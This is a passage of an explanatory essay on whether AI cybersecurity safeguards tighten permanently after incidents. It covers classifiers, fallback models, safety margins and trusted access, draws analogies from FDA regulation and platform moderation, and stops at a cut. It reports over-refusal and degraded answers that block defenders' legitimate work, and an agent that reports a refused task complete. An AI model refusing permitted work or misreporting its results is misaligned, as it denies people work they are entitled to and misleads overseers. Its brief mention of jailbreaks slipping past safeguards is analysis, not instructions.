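# Do incidents tighten AI safeguards for good, and do security defenders pay for it?

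## What is being claimed, and how do AI security safeguards work?

AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to language models that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. To keep criminals from using the models this way, the companies add safeguards, meaning any measure that stops a model from helping with a harmful task. The ratchet claim is that these safeguards tighten after a public incident and don't loosen afterwards, and that defenders bear most of the burden. A defender is anyone doing authorised work to protect systems, including incident responders, bug hunters, penetration testers (who attack a system with its owner's permission) and ordinary developers fixing a flaw.

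In one routine case, the maker of a company's web server software announces a flaw. Installing the fix means taking the server down, so the administrator asks a model whether the flaw can be exploited on this machine, with this version and these settings, and asks for a short test to prove it. Such a test is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that takes advantage of a software flaw. If it works, the company shouldn't put off the fix until the weekend. An intruder who had found the same server would want the same test and could ask for it in the same words. The wording of the request can't establish who owns the server, because anyone can type "my server".

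Security people call a request dual-use when it could serve either attack or defence. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a patch or a break-in. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about someone who asks how a piece of malware survives a reboot. Saying that one has permission does not help much, because attackers say it too, and in that paper's data models refused requests with a stated authorisation more often than requests without one.

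Some security work is less ambiguous. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists secure code review, patching known issues and finding flaws in one's own source code as things any user may do, and warns that the company's filters may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. The administrator's question begins with permitted work, but its final request, for a working test, is the kind the filters may interrupt.

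### The layers a request passes through

The innermost safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down certain requests by itself, such as help with stealing credentials. The user gets an ordinary written reply. Campbell and colleagues distinguish a hard refusal ("I can't help with that"), a soft refusal that deflects (perhaps to a professional), and degraded assistance, where the model answers but leaves out anything the user could act on. Degraded assistance is the easiest to miss because the administrator gets no sign that a better answer was possible. The remedies are informal: rephrasing the request, explaining its purpose, or asking a different model.

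Classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that on Claude Fable, the company's most capable family of generally available models, classifiers also check files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can set off a block. What the user sees depends on the product. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026) describes a developer who asked the coding tool Claude Code about configuration options for git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes) and got an error about "violative cyber content" with a link to an application form. OpenAI shows users of some GPT-5.6 models a notice that the request needs additional safety checks,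 after which the answer either continues or is replaced by the message "This content can't be shown". The company advises these users to narrow the request, state the defensive outcome they want and leave out unnecessary exploit details, which is hard to do when the question is whether an exploit works.

Refusal training and classifiers are separate safeguards, and a provider can remove one and leave the other. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many requests for advanced work, such as bypassing authentication or developing chains of exploits, each set-up completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with the outer screening removed for approved users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further for security work, completed 95.0%. Removing the outer screening made little difference on these requests because the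 model would have refused anyway. These were high-risk requests, though, and the screening may matter a lot more for everyday defence. OpenAI itself says that the screening can block legitimate work.

When a safeguard blocks a request, the provider can send it to a less capable model instead of refusing outright, which is called fallback. Requests that Fable blocks on cybersecurity grounds go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was still the case for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The user sees a notice and a label on the answer, and the conversation then stays on Opus. Users can switch back, but the original question is still in the conversation and may trigger the same block again, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. They can also turn off automatic switching,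 in which case the conversation pauses and they decide what to do. If Opus blocks the request as well, they can edit it again or apply for an exemption. Programmers who call the model from their own software through Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up.

OpenAI has done this in more than one way. In spring 2026, its coding tool Codex rerouted suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2, showed a notice in the product and recorded the model's name in the logs, according to a developer's guide, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). With GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets users choose whether to retry on a faster, weaker model.

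Account monitoring examines patterns across a user's requests, while a classifier examines a single request. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, enforcement combines automated and human review and takes account of severity and repeat behaviour. Enough flagged requests on one account can trigger extra checks on everything the user sends to the affected models, including requests unrelated to security. The checks lapse after a while, but new flags extend them. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation may temporarily lose access because of one person's activity if it does not give each user a separate identifier. It can appeal to support before the seven-day period ends.

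A flagged user may not be told why. In a forum post titled *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, one Codex customer complained of a warning that identified neither the prompt nor the rule behind it. The customer described the work as normal development of a web service, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. Even if the warning was justified, the customer couldn't tell from it what to avoid in future.

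The outermost layer is a trusted access programme, which gives verified users looser safeguards for security work. Anthropic's is called the Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI's is called Daybreak. The administrator with the web server would be a plausible applicant, since Anthropic lists exploit validation among the tasks that may need approval. Anthropic warns approved users that some permitted work may still be blocked. OpenAI keeps its reduced refusals off until an administrator turns them on, and in some products the user must turn them on too.

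### False positives and the safety margin

A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks. Over-refusal is the wider pattern in which the model itself or a classifier refuses legitimate requests. Companies sometimes define false positives more narrowly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defines one as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. By that definition, blocking a request made for an authorised penetration test could count as a correct result, because penetration testing is in scope, even though the tester gets no answer. A provider's false-positive rate can therefore be accurate and still understate how often defenders' legitimate requests are blocked.

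Some false positives are deliberate. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the provider believes that nearly all harmful requests score above 0.7. Because scores are noisy and attackers disguise what they want, the provider sets the threshold, the score at which the classifier blocks a request, at 0.4 instead of 0.7. The band between 0.4 and 0.7 is the safety margin. Requests in it are probably harmless, but the provider blocks them so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a safeguard into letting something through. A weak jailbreak may unlock only requests within the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous.

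Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company gave the model a much larger margin than any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users, so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that false positives were more common in cybersecurity than in some other categories. As of September 2026, it charged for requests blocked before any output only in the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, which did not include cybersecurity.

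### What a refusal costs

The simplest burden on defenders is delay. An extra check slows an answer, a refusal means another attempt, and an application for exemption takes days at best. Delay matters most during a live intrusion. Refusals can be worse for an autonomous agent, a model working through a task without supervision. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused question, while an agent may fail at that step and still report the job complete.

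Worse output is harder to see, but one comparison measures it unusually cleanly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same model with stricter safeguards on Fable, so the gap between their scores is a fair estimate of how much performance the safeguards remove. For version 5.1, the gap was 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a command line. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that the tasks involved no cybersecurity, so the loss affects programmers generally and defenders only in part. The same post adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests occurred on the fallback model. If so, users moved to that weaker model may also be getting one that is easier to attack.

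Some people will switch to another tool, which they must take time to set up and learn. Another large provider may be no better, because Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates across the leading models. The other option is an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without the developer's controls but which is usually less capable.

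Safeguards also create paperwork for people who have to prove their identity, describe their work and document their employer's security controls. They also reduce privacy. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic decided to keep business customers' data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to manage malicious activity. Anthropic's verification programme generally requires data retention as well. Security teams have particular reason to mind, because their conversations may describe vulnerabilities they have not yet fixed.

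### Splitting the ratchet claim

"Incidents tighten safeguards for good, and defenders pay" combines three claims that can be true or false separately: that incidents cause the tightening, that it is permanent, and that it hinders defenders. Limits could tighten permanently without any incident, for example because models became more dangerous. An incident could also lead to a short-lived restriction that greatly hindered defenders.

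The first part of the claim is that an incident caused a provider to tighten its safeguards when it would not otherwise have done so, at least not then. Good evidence would be a change aimed at the behaviour in the incident, or a provider's statement linking the two, as when Anthropic trained a new classifier after a US order took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Stronger evidence would be a comparison with a rival that had an equally capable model, had no incident, and left its limits unchanged. If the rival tightened just as much, or if the provider had already planned the change, the incident explains little. Rising capability is the main competing explanation, and a serious one. Anthropic chose Fable 5's large safety margin before launch, so the June order can't have caused it.

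The next part of the claim is that the tightening outlasted its reason. Testing this requires knowing what the reason was and when it lapsed. For example, a developer might have added a restriction to stop a particular jailbreak that it has since fixed by other means, or to limit access to an ability that freely available models have since acquired. Keeping the restriction after that supports the claim, while lifting it soon afterward counts against the claim. A restriction that stays because the danger remains doesn't count as a ratchet, however long it lasts.

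The claim that incidents tighten safeguards for good can mean two things. Under a strong ratchet, providers tighten limits after an incident and never loosen them, so one documented loosening refutes the claim for that case. Under a weak ratchet, providers later loosen the limits, but not back to where they would have been without the incident. That level may differ from the level before the incident, because limits might have tightened anyway if models were becoming more capable. A provider could therefore end up stricter than before the incident with no ratchet at work. Nobody can observe what the limits would have been without the incident, so evidence for a weak ratchet will nearly always be indirect, such as comparisons with similar models, similar firms or the trend before the incident.

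Counts of blocked requests need care for the same reason. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust. For users this is a loosening, whether Anthropic accepted more risk or built a classifier that makes fewer mistakes. But Fable 5.1 came out after the June order, so the comparison doesn't show whether either version is stricter or looser than the limits before the order. In general, blocks can also fall because discouraged users have stopped asking.

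The last claim is that defenders lost more than attackers or other users. Testing it requires refusal rates for defenders and a measure of how much attackers lost, after allowing for those who broke through the safeguards or moved to open-weight models. Campbell and colleagues argue that the burden falls unevenly, because attackers can pick tools that don't refuse while defenders inside organisations rely on ones that do. That is plausible, but all of their 2,390 prompts come from student defenders in a competition, so they measured the effect on defenders and inferred the effect on attackers. Evidence that attackers carried on with little extra effort or expense while defenders lost time or quality would support the claim. It would be wrong if the safeguards set attackers back more than defenders, or if most of the blocked work belonged to people with no security task, like the developer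 with the git hooks.

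## Why might an incident tighten safeguards more easily than time loosens them?

The idea that emergencies leave lasting controls comes from the study of government. Its best-known version is Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the US government's growth in the 20th century. In an introduction to the book's ideas, the Independent Institute, a think tank, lists three ingredients in Higgs's account: ideology, constraints on government, and crisis.

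Higgs, an economic historian, divides each episode into five stages. Government grows at its ordinary pace, expands suddenly during a war or depression, stays large for a while, shrinks, and then resumes ordinary growth from a higher starting point. For illustration, suppose a government of size 100 would have reached 110 over ten years of peace. Instead, a war takes it to 160, and afterwards it falls to 125. More than half of the wartime growth has been reversed, but the government is still 15 larger than it would have been without the war. If it had fallen to 110, there would be no ratchet, even though it would be larger than before the war. Higgs's own claim is therefore the weak ratchet.

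Higgs cares more about the scope of a government's authority than about its size. A government that hires more soldiers is doing more of what it already did, but one that drafts them has taken a new power over people. Similarly, an AI provider may block more requests for malware, or it may start blocking a task it used to allow.

Higgs argues that governments choose the draft because it hides the cost. Paying enough to attract volunteers would show up in everyone's taxes, whereas conscription puts much of the cost on the draftees, and nobody adds it up. Safeguards are fairly similar. A provider could pay people to review doubtful requests, and the wages would appear in its accounts. If it blocks the requests instead, defenders lose time, and the provider notices only if they complain or leave.

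Higgs partly accepts the usual explanation for why government doesn't shrink all the way back, which is that new agencies acquire staff and clients who resist closure. He puts more weight on changed beliefs. People who have lived under controls find that the predicted disasters did not happen. Officials get better at running the controls, which makes the controls less irritating, and nobody learns how to manage without them. The powers also stay available for other uses. In 1917 Congress let the president restrict dealings in gold and foreign exchange as a war measure, and in 1933 Franklin Roosevelt relied on the same law to close the banks. Strict limits on AI could last for similar reasons if fallback models and trusted access programmes make them tolerable enough that few people press for their removal.

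### Who gets blamed

Higgs's theory also allows for a simpler motive, which is avoiding blame. The political scientist Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. So politicians keep awkward issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, leave hard decisions to others or support whatever is already popular. A manager at an AI company who considers relaxing a limit has similar incentives. The manager will get fewer complaints if nothing goes wrong, but if an attacker gets through, there is a record of who approved the change and when.

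Weaver was writing about elected politicians, so the theory may not apply to companies that answer to paying customers. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, also argues that politics dominated by negative messages tends to end in stalemate. Stalemate would preserve existing restrictions, but it would also make new ones harder to adopt. On this view, an incident matters because it briefly makes inaction the more dangerous choice.

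The closest precedent is drug approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before a company can market it, can err by approving a drug that harms people or by holding back one that would have helped them. Patients harmed by an approved drug can often identify the cause, but those who die waiting usually never learn that a drug would have saved them.

Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, said he could not find one congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Pandolfi quotes him in *The Invisible Graveyard*, and the Daily Signal dates the remark to 1974. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that delayed approvals also get little press and that drug companies hesitate to antagonise the agency by complaining. A security firm that hopes to qualify for looser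 safeguards could have the same reason to keep quiet. These sources are all critical of the FDA, but a commissioner is well placed to know which hearings Congress held.

*Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) offers more direct evidence of motive. In the early 1980s, the two economists ran a training programme for FDA officials and asked why they were unwilling to act on their best estimate of an uncertain risk. The most common answer was that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had never approved thalidomide for that use, so the officials were frightened by a case in which their own agency had been right to be cautious.

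Viscusi and Zeckhauser express the bias as a weight, *w*, on each life a drug takes, where each life it saves counts as 1. If a drug raises a patient's chance of survival by *i* and its side effects lower that chance by *r*, the regulator approves it when *i* is greater than *w* × *r*. At *w* = 1.5, a drug with a 15% chance of saving the patient and a 10% chance of killing them breaks even. At *w* = 2, the regulator rejects it. At *w* = 1, which the two economists prefer, the same drug is clearly worth having because it adds five percentage points to the chance of survival.

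None of this proves that the FDA is too strict. In testimony to the US Senate, Ramachandran (2025) defended the agency's standards, arguing that they steer innovation towards protecting patients. Viscusi and Zeckhauser themselves cite research in which longer reviews were associated with fewer harmful reactions. A regulator that is biased towards caution can still prevent harm by being cautious. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* rightly argues that both kinds of error must be counted, since patients would be better off if faster approval caused hundreds of deaths but prevented thousands.

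It is hard to count both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals because more evidence accumulates about the approvals. Doctors keep observing a drug after it is approved, according to a commentary from FEE, a free-market foundation, so a bad approval tends to come to light. There is no such record for a rejected drug. AI providers have somewhat more to go on because they can reread a sample of blocked requests and judge how many look harmless. But they still can't see what happened next, such as whether the administrator from the previous section put off the fix until the weekend.

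### How alarm can outlast its evidence

Blame depends on what the public believes about a danger, and public concern can reinforce itself. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, by which people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A striking event supplies the example. People who know little about the risk adopt the view they hear around them, and others go along with it to avoid disapproval. Each expression of concern brings the example to mind more easily, so the concern seems better founded and more people repeat it. Activists, companies or officials with something to gain can encourage this process.

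The cascade stops when nobody can gain by changing what they say in public. The policy may survive even if later evidence discredits the original alarm, because a lone doubter would become unpopular and probably change no one's mind. Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a chemical waste site near Niagara Falls. By their account, scientists found the alleged health hazards essentially unfounded, yet two decades later people still feared abandoned waste dumps far more than experts thought reasonable. They also say such cascades can do good by forcing attention to long-ignored problems.

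Sunstein (2005) adds in *Precautions against What?* that a precaution always creates hazards of its own, and that which hazard people notice often depends on availability, or how easily examples come to mind. A break-in carried out with an AI model's help is much easier to recall than one that succeeded because a model would not help an administrator test a patch, since hardly anyone would trace the second break-in to the refusal.

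Still, an incident can tighten rules by teaching people something. *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004) makes this argument about the September 11, 2001 attacks. Airline security had rested on the assumptions that hijackers would not be willing to die and could not fly the aircraft. Once both assumptions had failed, an ordinary recalculation of costs and benefits was enough to explain stricter security, without a theory of panic. A jailbreak that defeats a safeguard also provides new information, so tightening after one can be sensible.

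### Choosing a threshold

A simple model helps to separate a sensible response from a ratchet. Wherever a provider sets its classifier's threshold, some malicious requests get through and the classifier blocks some legitimate ones. The total cost is

(missed attacks × cost of each) + (blocked legitimate requests × cost of each)

and the provider should choose the threshold that makes this total smallest. In practice, that means tightening as long as the next attack stopped is worth more than the legitimate requests lost in stopping it.

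In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 10,000 are malicious. At the current threshold, its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones. A stricter threshold would catch 99% but wrongly block 8%. It would stop 400 more malicious requests (9,900 instead of 9,500) and block 59,400 more legitimate ones (79,200 instead of 19,800). That is about 149 more legitimate requests blocked for each additional malicious one stopped, so the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if missing a malicious request does more than about 149 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one.

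At the looser threshold, the classifier blocks about two legitimate requests for every malicious one. Catching the last 400 malicious requests means blocking far more legitimate requests for each, which the average hides. The break-even ratio also depends heavily on how common malicious requests are. It would be about 29 to 1 if they made up 5% of the total, and about 1,500 to 1 if they made up 0.1%.

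Blocking 149 legitimate requests for each malicious one may still be worthwhile. If each blocked request wastes ten minutes on average, the stricter threshold uses up 9,900 hours of defenders' time, or about 25 hours for each malicious request stopped, and a serious break-in does far more harm than that. But stopping a request doesn't always prevent an attack. If nine in ten of the blocked attackers get the same help elsewhere, the provider blocks about 1,500 legitimate requests for each attack it prevents. The average also hides differences between cases, and a delay may matter much more to a defender in the middle of a live intrusion.

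Suppose the provider believes a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a blocked request, and so keeps the looser threshold. Then criminals use its model in a well-publicised theft. The provider pictures hearings, lawsuits and lost contracts, revises its estimate to 200, and tightens. It has no comparable reason to revise its view of how bad a blocked request is, because that harm is spread over 59,400 requests, most of them too minor to report, and falls largely on other people. The harm an attack does to society may not have changed, but the provider now expects to bear more of it.

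But this is not yet a ratchet, because if the estimate drifts back to 100 after a year, the provider should loosen its safeguards under the same rule. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) raises this objection to the theory that each emergency permanently enlarges the powers of government. It argues that the theory lacks a mechanism that lets powers rise and also stops them from falling.

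Blame could make limits harder to loosen than to tighten, if people judge an attack more harshly when it gets through a limit that the provider relaxed. Suppose, again for illustration, that such an attack harms the provider twice as much as one that gets through a limit it never tightened. Loosening would let through 400 more malicious requests, each counted at double the harm, so it would be worthwhile only if the ordinary ratio fell below about 74. Between 74 and 149, a provider that had tightened after an incident would stay strict, while one with the same model and beliefs but no incident would keep the looser threshold. This is a weak ratchet, because the width of that range depends entirely on the assumed doubling, and the range disappears if there is no extra penalty for relaxing a limit.

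### Three ways to loosen

Suppose the provider in the example has adopted the stricter threshold and now wants to block fewer legitimate requests. The obvious option is to move the threshold back, but that lets more malicious requests through. It could also build a more accurate classifier that catches just as many malicious requests but blocks fewer legitimate ones. Or it could change which tasks it allows, for example by having the classifier allow anyone's requests for help testing whether a known flaw is exploitable.

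The table below compares these using the same 1,000,000 requests. The more accurate classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate ones. The newly allowed task accounts for 59,000 of the legitimate requests that the provider had been blocking and 600 of the malicious ones.

| Setting | Malicious requests let through | Legitimate requests blocked | All requests blocked |
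|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 100 | 79,200 | 89,100 |
| Threshold moved back | 500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| More accurate classifier | 100 | 19,800 | 29,700 |
| One more task allowed | 700 | 20,200 | 29,500 |

All three changes cut the number of blocks by about two-thirds, so an outsider who saw only that figure could not tell them apart. But one lets through five times as many malicious requests as before, another lets through seven times as many, and the more accurate classifier lets through no more than before. To tell which change a provider made, an outsider would need the classifier's catch rate and false-positive rate on a fixed set of test requests, and the list of allowed tasks before and after the change. Even the catch rate can mislead once the list changes, because the provider may stop counting the 600 malicious requests as misses.

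This difference is important to the ratchet claim. Moving the threshold or allowing a new task means accepting more risk in return for more usefulness, and fear of blame discourages that decision. Nobody has to accept more risk to adopt a better classifier. So if blame keeps limits tight, we would expect providers to loosen them mostly through better classifiers and seldom announce that they have moved a threshold. A better classifier may not help defenders, though, because the provider could use it to catch more malicious requests while wrongly blocking just as many legitimate ones.

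### What pushes the other way

The FDA's history shows that a cautious institution can loosen. Many drugs reached European patients before American ones, and concern about this lag led to a 1992 law that set target times for reviews and charged drug companies fees to help pay for them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that the median time to approval fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003 for standard drugs, and from 14 months to about 6 for priority ones. Protest by dying patients, who were organised and angry rather than a dispersed interest, also worked. In October 1988 AIDS activists held a demonstration called Seize Control of the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster process for HIV drugs. In both cases, though, the agency mainly sped up its decisions and left its general tests of safety and effectiveness unchanged. The nearest AI equivalent would be quicker approval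 for verified defenders, with the same threshold as before for everyone else.

AI companies ought to feel this pressure more than a regulator does. A programmer who is tired of refusals can switch to another model the same afternoon, whereas a drug company seeking American approval has no rival agency to turn to. A provider also loses business when it blocks legitimate requests, so it bears some of the cost of its false positives. Competition does less to loosen safeguards if every leading provider fears the same bad publicity, because they may all tighten together and leave customers without a less restrictive alternative. It can even favour strictness, as when Anthropic accepted a wide safety margin on Fable 5 so that it could release the model broadly.

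Complaints reveal where safeguards block legitimate work, at least when they come from customers the provider wants to keep. They are a biased sample, since a large security firm has an account manager to complain to, unlike a volunteer who maintains free software. Engineers can also improve the classifier so that careful safeguards block less legitimate work.

Time may also make safeguards easier to loosen. If people judge danger by how easily they can recall an example, an incident should seem less likely to recur once it drops out of the news, and a provider can relax a limit without much notice. But fading attention doesn't give the provider any particular reason to do so, and the people who wanted the limit relaxed may have lost interest by then or found another tool.

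### Has Higgs's ratchet held up?

The evidence for the original theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined US federal spending since 1800. Spending appeared to ratchet up after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression, but only the ratchets after the First World War and the Depression remained clear once Holcombe allowed for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's spending to resemble the last. Both coincided with a lasting rise in the underlying growth rate early in the 20th century, which may explain what looked like the after-effects of crises. Higgs could reply that he set out to explain the growth of authority, which spending measures poorly.

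Cross-country research doesn't settle whether crises expand government permanently. Young and Bologna's *Crises and Government* (2016) studied 70 countries from 1966 to 2010 and found that crises generally had no statistically significant effect on the size or scope of government after five or ten years. Inflation and currency crises were followed by less regulation, the opposite of a ratchet. Bjørnskov and Rode studied 68 countries between 1975 and 2010 and found that the response depended on who was in power, with centrist and left-wing governments intervening more after a crisis. A summary of their work by IREF, a European research institute, calls the earlier cross-country evidence mixed. However, these were mostly economic crises, and a financial crash that discredits regulation is a poor model for a security breach that strengthens the case for it.

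The deeper difficulty is knowing what would have happened without a crisis. A 2014 debate on the economics blog Econlib centered on Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and still acquired a large government. One side argued that this showed governments grow without crises. The other replied that the wars were a crisis for Sweden even without fighting, and that its spending fell only part of the way back after 1945, much as Higgs would expect. If a country at peace can count as having had the crisis, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

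Posner and Vermeule think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of presidential power better than a series of emergencies does. For AI safeguards, the corresponding trend is rising capability. Its effect is hard to separate from the effect of incidents, because more capable models make incidents more likely.

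## What happened after scandals over online content?

Social media companies were running classifiers on their users' posts long before AI companies ran them on prompts. The systems work in much the same way, and both produce false positives. This history is easier to check than the growth of governments, because platforms publish how much they remove, users can appeal, and outsiders can see whether a video is still up. Five cases since 2017 can be compared by what set off the change, what became stricter, which legitimate users lost out, and whether anyone reversed it.

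### Terrorist propaganda and evidence of war crimes

In early 2017 big advertisers boycotted YouTube because their ads had run next to terrorist propaganda. Until then YouTube had mostly relied on users to flag videos for human review, according to Tubefilter (2017). Huddleston (2017), in *YouTube Is Using Machine Learning to Combat Terror Content*, notes that the company's changes that summer also followed criticism of online platforms by Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister.

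In August 2017, YouTube reported in *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online* that new machine-learning software had, in about a month, more than doubled the number of videos the company removed for violent extremism. Over 75% of that month's removals came before anyone had flagged the video. YouTube also, in effect, added a safety margin by restricting some videos that broke none of its rules. Those containing controversial religious or supremacist material stayed online behind a warning, with no comments, recommendations or advertising income.

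Syrians filming the war were among those who lost out. The country's independent media had collapsed, so residents' own videos made up much of the record. Footage of a bombed street can come from a rescuer or a propagandist, and Jeff Deutch of the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves such footage, called AI "notoriously context-blind" (Taipei Times, 2020). The group counted some 180 channels connected with Syria that closed in the months after YouTube introduced the software (The New Arab). It got about 20 of them back, with some 400,000 videos.

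Online evidence of rights violations continued to disappear. In 2019, Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, writing for the Syrian Archive and two other rights groups, counted at least 206,077 videos of rights violations that had become unavailable on YouTube by May, including 381 of airstrikes on hospitals and other medical facilities. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*, published in September 2020, reports that 361,061 of the 1,748,358 YouTube videos in the Syrian Archive's whole collection that June, or 21%, were no longer online. Human Rights Watch also checked 5,396 posts cited in its own reports and found 619, about 11%, missing.

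These figures count missing posts, whether or not platforms removed them by mistake. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that some users may have deleted their posts or made them private. Even a justified removal can deprive a court of evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based largely on seven videos of killings, some of which his own unit had posted. So Human Rights Watch mainly asks companies to archive what they take down, rather than to leave it all up.

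Reinstatements are better evidence of error, since the company has reviewed its decision and reversed it. The Syrian Archive's parent organisation, Mnemonic, has helped get 650,357 items restored. But platforms often restore a whole channel at once. The 20 channels that were restored in 2017 held about 20,000 videos each, so Mnemonic's total may represent far fewer wrong decisions.

Appeals also miss many mistaken removals. In the first quarter of 2020 Facebook removed 6.3 million pieces of what it classed as terrorist propaganda, and users appealed 180,100 of those removals. Facebook restored 22,900 items on appeal and another 199,200 that nobody had appealed, so appeals revealed only about a tenth of the mistakes it corrected. Al Jaloud and colleagues point out that the person who posted a war video may be unable to appeal because they are dead, in prison or without access to email.

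YouTube restored individual videos but kept the automated screening. The reason for the screening remained. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed part of an attack that killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and governments pressed platforms to remove such material faster. The platforms also share a database of digital fingerprints of terrorist files, which had over 300,000 entries by July 2020, so one company's mistake can also block a file on several competitors' sites.

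Removing too little content can be worse than removing too much. Facebook has admitted that it failed to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar, where in 2017 the army drove more than 740,000 Rohingya out of the country. An expert on Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that Facebook had too few moderators who could read Burmese. Some of the tighter moderation that followed such episodes was overdue.

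### A law that prosecutors hardly used

The US Congress passed FOSTA (the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act) out of concern that traffickers were selling victims through online advertisements. Federal authorities used existing law to seize Backpage, the largest site for buying and selling sex, on April 6, 2018, five days before FOSTA became law. FOSTA weakened Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, and made it a crime to run a site with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Aggravated cases carry up to 25 years in prison.

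FOSTA's supporters had said it would help the police, as Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) recalls. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors had used the new offence once. Prosecutors told GAO that the law was still new and that older statutes worked well. They had brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such sites from 2014 through 2020, some of them before FOSTA existed. No court had awarded restitution or damages under FOSTA. Investigations had become harder because many sites had moved overseas and buyers and sellers had scattered across other platforms.

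Senator Warren's office, in its summary of the *SAFE SEX Workers Study Act*, a bill to study FOSTA's effects, blames the law for closing numerous websites and user accounts and for pushing many sex workers into riskier work on the street. Brookings, a think tank, draws much the same conclusion from the available studies, but says only that the law "likely" increased the danger. It is hard to be more definite because sex workers would have lost Backpage that same week even without FOSTA, and GAO attributes the upheaval in the market to both events.

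People disagree about whether sex workers count as legitimate users, since prostitution is illegal in 49 of the 50 states. Other people affected by FOSTA are more clearly legitimate users. According to The Verge, those who sued in 2018 to overturn the law included a massage therapist who offers no sexual services and the Internet Archive, a digital library. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2023 but read it narrowly.

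Congress has not loosened FOSTA-SESTA. A bill to study the law, reintroduced in December 2024, is meant as a first step towards repeal, Reason (2024) reports, but it would change nothing by itself. Most of the pressure is for stricter rules. *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA*, by NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, argues that the law is too weak. In February 2026 lawmakers marked Section 230's 30th anniversary by calling for its protection to end within two years, according to *US lawmakers use Section 230 anniversary to push for its repeal* (Dinzeo, 2026).

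### YouTube and the hacking lessons

YouTube's ban on hacking tutorials is the case closest to cybersecurity, but its cause is unclear. Robertson (2019) reports that the company added hacking and phishing lessons to its examples of banned videos early in 2019, and Acunetix's *YouTube Bans* dates the wording to April 5. The wording covered showing people how to bypass computer security or steal passwords. None of the reports connects the change with a particular attack, and YouTube said the rule wasn't new.

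Few people noticed until July, when Kody Kinzie, who taught beginners about computer security in a series called *Cyber Weapons Lab*, tried to upload a video about launching fireworks over Wi-Fi. YouTube refused it because the channel had a strike, a penalty that suspends uploads, for an earlier lesson on a known Wi-Fi flaw. Kinzie complained publicly, the press covered it, and YouTube restored the videos within days. A spokesperson quoted by DV Hardware said the company had flagged the channel by mistake and that "sometimes we make the wrong call". ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos* (2017) reports that YouTube had used the same words about Syrian war videos two years earlier.

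YouTube reversed the decision but left the rule in place. *YouTube’s Policy on Hacking Tutorials is Problematic* (2019), by the security researcher MalwareTech, argues that an average moderator can't tell a good hacking video from a bad one. If that's right, similar mistakes were bound to follow, and a teacher with 200 subscribers could not count on a newspaper covering theirs. One well-publicised case doesn't show how many others there were.

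### When the moderators went home

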